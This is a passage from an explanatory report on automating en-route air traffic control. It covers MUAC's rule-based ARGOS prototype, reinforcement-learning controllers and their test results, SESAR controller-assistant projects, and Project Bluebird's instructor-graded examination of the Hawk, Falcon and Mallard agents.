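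The traffic may also have been easier than usual for MUAC. In the simulation, 67 of the 104 flights entered and left at the same level, so only 36% had to climb or descend. The centre's own figure is 80%, but the two probably aren't directly comparable, because a flight may be level in one sector and climb in the next. Still, results from mostly level traffic may not apply to the centre's harder sectors.

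### Which flights to hand over

The next step was to find out what makes a flight complex. De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, took up MUAC's distinction between basic and non-basic flights. Most earlier measures describe the complexity of a whole sector. They help a manager decide how many controllers the sector needs, but not which flight to give to a program.

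In an experiment that de Rooij describes in the thesis, controllers looked at pictures of real traffic, each with one flight added, and rated how complex that flight seemed. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the very simple and very complex flights. The most important factor was whether the flight might come near others in space and time. De Rooij concluded that a program might not need a separate way of sorting flights for each controller.

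This supports the first step of Path B, because a program can begin with the flights that everyone considers simple. It is less helpful for the later steps, because as the program takes on more traffic, the boundary moves into the middle of the scale, where the ratings were less reliable.

The last Delft experiment compared two ways of dividing realistic traffic between controllers and the program. One assigned whole streams of flights to the program, and the other considered how flights would interact. Controllers preferred the second, which was also slightly more efficient. They needed the program to be able to give the same instructions as they could and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise it created mixed conflicts that a controller would have avoided.

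Dividing flights by interaction can keep two conflicting aircraft under the same control, which avoids much of the problem of mixed pairs. This depends on predicting the interactions early enough, so errors in trajectory prediction affect both how the flights are divided and how the conflicts are resolved.

These experiments give Path B better support than it had in 2019. But the controllers all came from MUAC, and one of its staff, Adam Tisza, helped to design the research, so there is little independent evidence from other centres. The experiments also can't show whether a controller could take over when the program stopped working, because De Rooij excluded automation failures from the thesis.

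### Who would be liable

If a controller makes a mistake, a court may ask whether they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. This test is harder to apply when a program chose and sent the clearance and the controller was not expected to check it.

Hendrickx reports that MUAC examined liability in a legal case for ARGOS, using a method from SESAR and help from the consultancy Deep Blue. According to the case, liability would move from the operators to organisations and producers, and its basis would move from negligence to defectiveness. A court would then ask whether the product was as safe as it should have been.

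If ARGOS sent an aircraft through the level of another because its model predicted too fast a climb, the inquiry under the new approach would begin with the model, the tests it had passed and the conditions in which the centre allowed it to run, rather than with the controller on duty, as under the old approach. This is fairer to a controller who had no part in the decision, and it gives the organisation a strong reason to define the limits of basic traffic carefully.

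Moving liability to producers might place much of it on EUROCONTROL, which both develops ARGOS and runs MUAC. With a purchased system, the provider and the manufacturer could dispute their shares. The liability may therefore make deployment less attractive to EUROCONTROL, although Hendrickx doesn't report that it has.

The shift in liability is also hard to reconcile with some descriptions of the controller's role. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues assumed in 2022 that controllers would remain ultimately responsible for all flights in their area, including those the program directed. If controllers must supervise the program, a court could still find them negligent for missing its mistakes. MUAC would have to settle how much supervision it expects before the legal case could protect anyone.

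MUAC's position on certification became more definite over time. In 2019 it listed the regulations, legality, liability, oversight and certification of highly automated operation as matters still to assess, and named HUCAN, the later SESAR certification project, alongside them. By 2023 Hendrickx intended to use the existing certification process. Readable rules should make that easier than it would be for a machine-learned controller. De Rooij and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024, writing that legal and certification barriers still ruled out any technology that makes and carries out control decisions automatically.

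### Still a prototype in late 2026

The prototype had reached version 2.19 by Hendrickx's presentation in 2023. ARGOS was very likely still a prototype in December 2026, since it was not in operation that January and EUROCONTROL signed the contract for further programming in July.

It is unclear whether ARGOS has run on live traffic data. The 2019 version ran in simulation, with an automatic controller and automatic pilots that responded after random delays. MUAC's presentations don't mention a trial in shadow mode, but a control centre could run one on its own data without announcing it.

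MUAC has not published a date for putting ARGOS into service. Its 2019 sketch of the future control room is set on 12 December 2028, and the CONOPS 2030 plan gives the end of the decade as the target for a wider set of changes. De Rooij writes that MUAC intends ARGOS to make only suggestions at first, so that controllers can come to trust it and the centre can validate it. It would take full control of some flights later. This is a prudent start, but it resembles the first steps of Path A. Controllers would have to judge the program's advice, and would face the difficulties that the MUFASA and MAHALO experiments found.

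No published account explains why ARGOS has not entered service. The best-documented obstacle is that the work is unfinished. Hendrickx's list of advanced requirements was long, and researchers were still studying the boundary between basic and complex flights in January 2026, when Verkade (2026) presented a Delft master's thesis on it, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, with Tisza on the examining committee. The shortage of aircraft that can report their intended routes is also well documented, as are the legal barriers to such systems in general, but it is an inference that either has delayed ARGOS.

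MUAC may have little urgent need for the system, but this is also only an inference. The centre's delays averaged 16.8 seconds per flight in 2025, within its target of 18.6, and it had enough controllers. It plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, which suggests that it doesn't expect ARGOS to replace many controllers soon. The original use, automating the hours between 01:00 and 03:00, would relieve boredom but may not reduce the number of people on the shift if a controller has to stay at the centre in case the program fails.

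## Tests of learned controllers and of the agents built beside them

Unlike ARGOS, which follows rules that people wrote, a learned controller has no such rules to inspect, so its developers must judge it mainly by testing it. Most of these tests measure how often aircraft come too close to each other. In 2025, British instructors examined two other programs against a stricter standard, and neither met it.

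### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

Reinforcement learning divides control into short steps. At each step the program receives a description of the traffic, called the state, and chooses an action from a fixed list. The simulator then moves the aircraft forward and returns a number, called the reward.

For the crossing aircraft A and B, the state might contain their positions, headings and speeds. The actions might be to turn B 10 degrees left, turn it 10 degrees right, or do nothing. The reward might be −1 for every step the aircraft spend less than 5 miles apart, −0.01 for every instruction, and +1 when B reaches its exit. One run from entry to exit is called an episode. The program starts with no rule such as "pass behind the other aircraft". Its first turns are almost random, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

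The consequences of a turn may appear only minutes later, so the program has to aim for the total of its future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts six seconds, a loss of separation ten minutes ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If γ were 0.9, it would count for almost nothing, so the program would gain little by acting early to prevent it.

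Many systems train two neural networks together. One, called the policy, chooses actions, and the other estimates how much reward to expect from a given state. If a turn earns more reward than estimated, training makes the policy more likely to choose that turn in similar traffic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, also limits how much one round of training can change the policy, so that a few lucky episodes don't change it drastically.

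Early learned controllers had far fewer actions to choose from than human controllers have, according to *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). In 2019, Brittain and Wei's program could change only the speed of aircraft that were all at one level, while Wang and colleagues' program changed headings instead. Dalmau and Allard's 2020 program could change both speed and heading, but not level. A program that Vouros and colleagues presented in 2022 could change all three, but its safety reward penalised only actual losses of separation, and not other clearances that a controller would call dangerous.

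### One flight among 48 others

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, report detailed results for a more recent program with a wider choice of actions. They trained it to fly a single aircraft to a waypoint across a 400-kilometre square of airspace with three flight levels and twelve straight routes full of other traffic.

The state contains the aircraft's own position, speed, heading and level, the same kind of information about the three nearest aircraft, and the position of the waypoint. At each step the program can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, change its speed by 50 knots, move it up or down one level, or combine these. With three choices for each of heading, speed and level, it has 27 possible actions.

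Li and colleagues argue that learned controllers tend to settle on one solution. A program that has learned to turn right may have no alternative when another aircraft blocks that side. To keep several solutions available, they used diffusion, a technique better known for generating images. The program starts with random scores for the 27 actions and refines them in ten passes, so two different actions, such as a left turn and a climb, can both end up with high scores. It then carries out the highest-scoring action.

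Training took 10,000 episodes and became harder in twelve stages. The first stage had three other aircraft and a required distance of 4.5 kilometres, and the last had 36 aircraft and a required distance of 10 kilometres (about 5.4 nautical miles). The program moved up a stage once it had succeeded in at least 90 of the previous 100 episodes. The researchers then ran 1,000 test episodes at each of three traffic levels, and gave the same tests to programs trained by older methods.

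| Program | Other aircraft | Reached the waypoint | Lost separation at least once | Came within 200 metres | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 24 | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion | 36 | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Diffusion | 48 | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 48 | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

A further test gives some support to the argument for keeping several options. When the researchers replaced diffusion with an ordinary policy that favours one action, the program lost separation in 12.3% of runs in the heaviest traffic, compared with 2.8% with diffusion.

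In the first column of results, a run could count as a success even if the aircraft had passed too close to another, because the simulator recorded the loss of separation and let the flight continue. A loss-of-separation rate of 2.8%, or one flight in 36, would mean 140 a day at Maastricht, which handles about 5,000 flights daily. The comparison is only illustrative, because the researchers made the test traffic deliberately difficult and the other aircraft never gave way.

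The other aircraft never reacted and flew straight along their routes at 800 kilometres an hour. The simulation had no uncertainty about wind or pilots' responses, and the controlled aircraft did not have to leave the sector at an agreed level. The program could give a new instruction at every step without penalty. It received information about only the three nearest aircraft, so a harmless flight on a parallel track 20 kilometres away would be included ahead of one approaching head-on from 60 kilometres.

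The reward gave safety little weight. The penalty was 0.5 for a loss of separation and 1 for a near collision, but the program also received a small penalty at every step based on its distance from the waypoint. In the heaviest traffic, the efficiency part of the reward averaged about −96 a flight, or −0.32 a step. A loss of separation therefore reduced the reward by about as much as one and a half extra steps of flying. This may explain why PPO finished training with a slightly higher total reward than the diffusion program, although it lost separation far more often.

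The stated step length of about 30 seconds also doesn't fit the results. In light traffic the program needed 258 steps on average to reach the waypoint, which would be more than two hours, but an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour could cross the square from corner to corner in 42 minutes. Either the steps were much shorter than stated or the program made very long detours.

If the steps really lasted 30 seconds, two aircraft meeting head-on would close about 13 kilometres between steps. A simulator that checked distances only once a step would usually miss an approach within 200 metres. The French team had avoided this by advancing its traffic in steps of a few seconds. The comparison between the programs may still be fair, since they all used the same simulator, but the absolute rates are not reliable enough to estimate safety.

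### Fewer and larger instructions

A human controller can turn an aircraft 70 degrees with one instruction, but a program limited to 10-degree turns needs seven, and the pilot has to answer each one. Letting the program choose from every possible turn would solve this, but a longer list of actions makes training slower.

The action-stacking study by Carvell and colleagues kept the short list and made frequent instructions costly. If n is the number of six-second steps since the last instruction, the program loses

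1 − n/10

at every step until a minute has passed, even if it gives no further instruction. Each new instruction starts the count again. Two turns given one after the other therefore share most of the penalty, while two turns a minute apart each incur all of it. The cheapest way to make a large turn is then to give all the small turns in a burst and stay silent afterwards. When the trained program runs, a second piece of software asks it for one action after another before the simulator moves, adds up identical turns, and issues the total as a single instruction.

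The simulation had two Boeing 757s flying at the same level in an invented sector for half an hour. When the program, which had five possible actions, only had to guide them along their routes, it gave an average of 113 instructions without the penalty, 14.5 with it, and 7.2 after the software combined the turns. A program trained with 37 actions gave 6.3 instructions, which is not a significant difference.

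The researchers then trained the program to keep the two aircraft apart as well. Unlike the program of Vouros and colleagues, it lost reward for a predicted approach, before any loss of separation. In simplified form, the penalty was

P = (1 − d/150) × e^(−(s/5)²)

where d is the present distance between the aircraft in nautical miles and s is the closest distance the simulator predicts. For aircraft 75 miles apart, the penalty is 0.50 if they are due to collide, 0.18 if they are due to pass at 5 miles, and 0.01 if they are due to pass at 10. This reward encourages early action and a margin above the minimum.

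In 100 test runs, aircraft lost separation once under the program with five actions and nine times under a program trained with 37. The comparison involves one trained program of each kind, so repeating the training might give a different result. Even one loss in 50 hours of traffic with only two aircraft is far too many for a control room.

The number of instructions rose sharply again when the program also had to keep the aircraft apart. The better program gave an average of 81 in half an hour, eleven times as many as for navigation alone. At the same rate per aircraft, a sector with twenty aircraft would need an instruction about every two seconds, too often for anyone to speak or answer them by radio. The run that the researchers illustrated needed only seven, so the average is a better guide to how the program performed. The study had reduced the number of actions the program had to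 learn, but it hadn't yet produced a usable way of controlling even two aircraft in conflict.

### Assistants that learn from controllers

Several European projects have used learning for a more modest purpose, to help a controller decide. In March 2025, France's national civil aviation school, ENAC, and Airbus Defence and Space tested one such assistant for the SESAR project JARVIS. The en route controllers who took part each had more than ten years' experience. According to ENAC (2025), they separated traffic over three days under three conditions:

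- a tool that only detected conflicts
- the same tool with advice from a program trained on real controllers' decisions
- the same tool with advice based on expert judgement.

Comparing the first condition with the third shows whether advice helps, and comparing the second with the third shows whether learning adds anything to rules that experts could have written. MAHALO had compared different kinds of advice, but none came from expert rules.

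In its account of the late-March session, ENAC describes the advice as a ranking. A conflict tool proposes trajectories that it predicts will be free of conflicts, and the assistant puts those a controller would prefer at the top. If the tool's predictions are right, the learned part can make a poor suggestion but not an unsafe one. The assistant shares the name CORA with an earlier EUROCONTROL project, which had planned a similar ordered list.

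ENAC planned another session for May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year. CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* gave mid-2026 as the target for evidence of benefits. Neither account includes an acceptance rate, a response time or a count of separation losses, so there is still no public result comparing learned and expert advice. The project's aims were limited in any case, as CORDIS lists the assistant's target as readiness level 4, two levels below HAVEN's.

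AWARE, another SESAR project, worked on a different weakness of automated advice. The program giving the advice normally has no information about what the controller has already noticed. A warning may prevent a loss of separation if the controller has missed a conflict, but it only distracts a controller who has seen the conflict and is waiting for the right moment to turn one aircraft. In a progress report on CORDIS, the partners describe an assistant that takes account of the controller's intentions and goals, and suggest it could help bring a controller's attention back to the traffic.

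SESAR Joint Undertaking's *AWARE* gives the project's dates as June 2024 to 30 November 2026 and its cost as €1.9 million. The international federation of controllers' associations was one of the partners. The University of Zagreb reports that the team showed its system and its tools for tracking attention to more than fifty participants at an open day in Iceland. The university calls these key results, but a demonstration can't show how often the program judged a controller's attention correctly. The worse mistake would be to assume wrongly that the controller had seen a conflict, since the program might then hold back the warning.

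Other work on systems to support people, like JARVIS and AWARE, was continuing in 2026. CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* describes TADA, a project that uses records of controllers' past decisions to recommend actions in the busy airspace around airports. In June, DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) announced demonstrators from LOKI, a four-year project that studied how professionals and AI systems could work together safely.

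### An examination written for trainees

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested programs that control traffic themselves. Wesson and Spencer had already tested programs on American training problems. The Bluebird team also adopted the marking used in training, so instructors judged a program much as they would judge a student.

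The test is based on NATS's five-month first course for trainees. Students work through about thirty simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, then take examination exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues describe how the course was adapted for programs in fifteen workshops with controllers and instructors. The programs could practise on the thirty exercises as often as their developers liked, but the examination exercises stayed hidden.

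Each program controlled three thirty-minute exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, wrote a report and graded the program on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, using a four-grade scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read all the reports and gave a final verdict on each subject. The programs did not have to speak to pilots, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were already in place.

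Neither Hawk nor Falcon, the two candidates, was a learned controller. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their paths and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, then improves all the paths together with an evolutionary algorithm, as the French team had done with a genetic algorithm.

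| Program and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four subjects |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon and Hawk both failed because a pass requires a satisfactory verdict in every subject. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every solution to meet the agreed exit level. In January, Hawk delivered three aircraft at the wrong level. One missed by so much that it affected two sectors above, and Hawk did not hold it back while it climbed or descended. Hawk's developers then changed its rules to give exit levels more priority and to detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft Hawk handled left at its agreed level.

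The written reports clearly helped the developers, but they also make the improvement harder to interpret. Carvell and colleagues mention only three examination exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on the same ones after its developers had read what went wrong the first time. Some of the progress may not carry over to exercises the developers know nothing about.

### Why no loss of separation was not enough

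Neither Falcon nor Hawk failed because aircraft came too close. Falcon had no losses of separation, and the assessor wrote that Hawk maintained separation throughout. But the assessor also recorded one unsafe clearance by Hawk and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". (The published comments do not give the round to which these belong.)

For example, suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 35,000, and another, level at 33,000, will come within 5 miles of it in four minutes. If the first aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be safely above the other by then, at 35,000 feet. If it climbs at only 900, it will be at 33,600, and the two will lose separation. A program that clears it straight to 35,000 relies on the aircraft climbing fast enough. A trainee learns to clear it to 32,000 first and let it continue once the other aircraft has passed. Then the two stay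 separated even if the climb is slow, the radio fails or the controller forgets about them.

The riskier clearance saves fuel and usually works, and in a simulator whose aircraft always climb as predicted, it never fails. The perfect scores in fast-time simulation and the learned controllers' rates of lost separation are therefore weak evidence of whether an instructor would accept the same decisions.

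A short test also provides more evidence under the stricter standard. An hour and a half without a loss of separation proves very little, as with Spencer's two scenarios. But six failures to ensure separation in that time, or one every 15 minutes, are enough to show that the fault lies in the program's method.

To check how well instructors agreed on grades, the team had at least seven of them independently mark each of 19 half-hour recordings, some of human trainees and some of programs. Spearman's rank correlation between instructors averaged 0.59, on a scale where 1 means two instructors put the recordings in the same order and about 0 means their orders were unrelated.

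That is moderate agreement. Randomly shuffling the grades never produced agreement close to it, and the instructors graded programs about as consistently as they graded people. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether one instructor is stricter than another, and a single grade from a single instructor could easily have been different. Hawk's failure in safety is better supported, because it came from a list of specific incidents that others could check.

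The simulator was probably accurate enough for the purpose. When the team replayed trainees' instructions in it, aircraft were on average within about a quarter of a mile of the positions in the college's records and within 40 feet of the recorded heights. In one of the three exercises, nearly 8% of aircraft exceeded the limits the instructors had suggested, and the team checked these by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

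### Mallard's answer: simulate before acting

A third Bluebird program, Agent Mallard, is meant to build the missing standard into its decisions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard as a rule-based program that tests every plan in a simulation before issuing a clearance.

Mallard starts by giving each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if it were alone in the sector. It then simulates the next hour, first as predicted and then with different winds and slower pilots. In one set of runs, every aircraft loses radio contact and continues for 15 minutes on its last clearance. This test comes close to the instructors' definition of ensuring separation. In the example above, the clearance to 35,000 feet should fail in a run with a slow climb, while the clearance to 32,000 feet should pass in every run.

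When a run reveals a conflict, Mallard classifies it as one of 36 types, based on whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their tracks and their relative speeds. Each type has a list of solutions in order of preference. Mallard inserts the first solution into the two aircraft's plans and simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, and if it can't, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list. Spencer's earlier program searched only one step deep, so it missed plans that needed a second change.

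To keep this search manageable, Mallard works only in airspace with fixed lanes. Each route has a lane 3.5 miles to each side of its centre. Two aircraft meeting head-on can each move to the lane on its own left, which puts them 7 miles apart. If each stays within a mile of its lane, they pass at least 5 miles apart, and they stay apart even if the radio fails. The navigation standard for these lanes requires that accuracy for only 95% of the flying time, so the margin is less certain than the paper implies.

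Two other limits affect how much safety the simulation can provide. First, a set of trial runs can miss a rare danger. If a harmful combination of wind and slow response occurred once in 1,000 cases, 100 random runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Second, Mallard, as published, can make at most three changes in one search, although it looks an hour ahead. It could not resolve four unrelated conflicts in that hour unless one change removed two of them. If it failed, it would send the aircraft to unoccupied levels and call for a human controller, which its developers count as a failure. They can raise the limit, but with five solutions for each conflict, a fourth change would increase the possible sequences from 125 to 625.

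Controllers who went through examples with the developers said that Mallard's reasoning broadly resembled their own. The program has resolved conflicts in a few of the training exercises, but it has not been tested on the examination. Its design is a sensible response to the criticism of Hawk, but it is still unknown whether the program would satisfy an instructor.

### Do simplified problems explain the slow progress?

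Carvell and colleagues argue that a major reason for the lack of progress is that academic researchers have been solving the wrong problem. They say researchers simplify air traffic control until it suits their technology, and the resulting programs are of little use in a real control room.

The learned controllers support this. Li and colleagues' program flew one aircraft through traffic that never reacted, and the action-stacking program controlled two aircraft at one level. Neither had to deliver an aircraft to the next sector at an agreed height while keeping it clear of conflicts. Hawk's results also support this. In seven months, Hawk, which was built around the real course, went from four unsatisfactory verdicts to one. However, Hawk follows written rules, so its progress doesn't show that a learned controller would improve as quickly on the same exercises.

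The argument is much weaker as an explanation for half a century. Reinforcement learning came to air traffic control only in the late 2010s, so its simplifications can't have held back the programmes of the previous forty years. AERA's planners considered the whole American system, and their programme ended amid rising costs and delays. TRACT went through trials with real providers, who then left it out of the next project. ARGOS is the clearest counterexample. An operating centre is building it for its own airspace, with its own controllers and agreements with neighbours, and it is still a prototype after at least seven years.

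The Bluebird researchers name other causes. In the action-stacking study, they mention safety demands and the difficulty of requiring airlines to install equipment, both of which slow any new technology in this field. In the paper on Mallard, they add that people find learned controllers hard to understand and verify. A more realistic simulator would not remove any of these obstacles, and it might make the last one worse, because a program that can handle more kinds of traffic has more behaviour to check.

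The argument therefore explains why good results from learned controllers have had so little effect on control rooms, but not why earlier systems stopped. Researchers could test the argument directly by training a learned controller on the thirty practice exercises and giving it the same examination as Hawk. The published results cover only Hawk and Falcon. In January 2026 the Bluebird team said it would soon release an open sector and a set of exercises of similar realism, which would let outside groups try this test.
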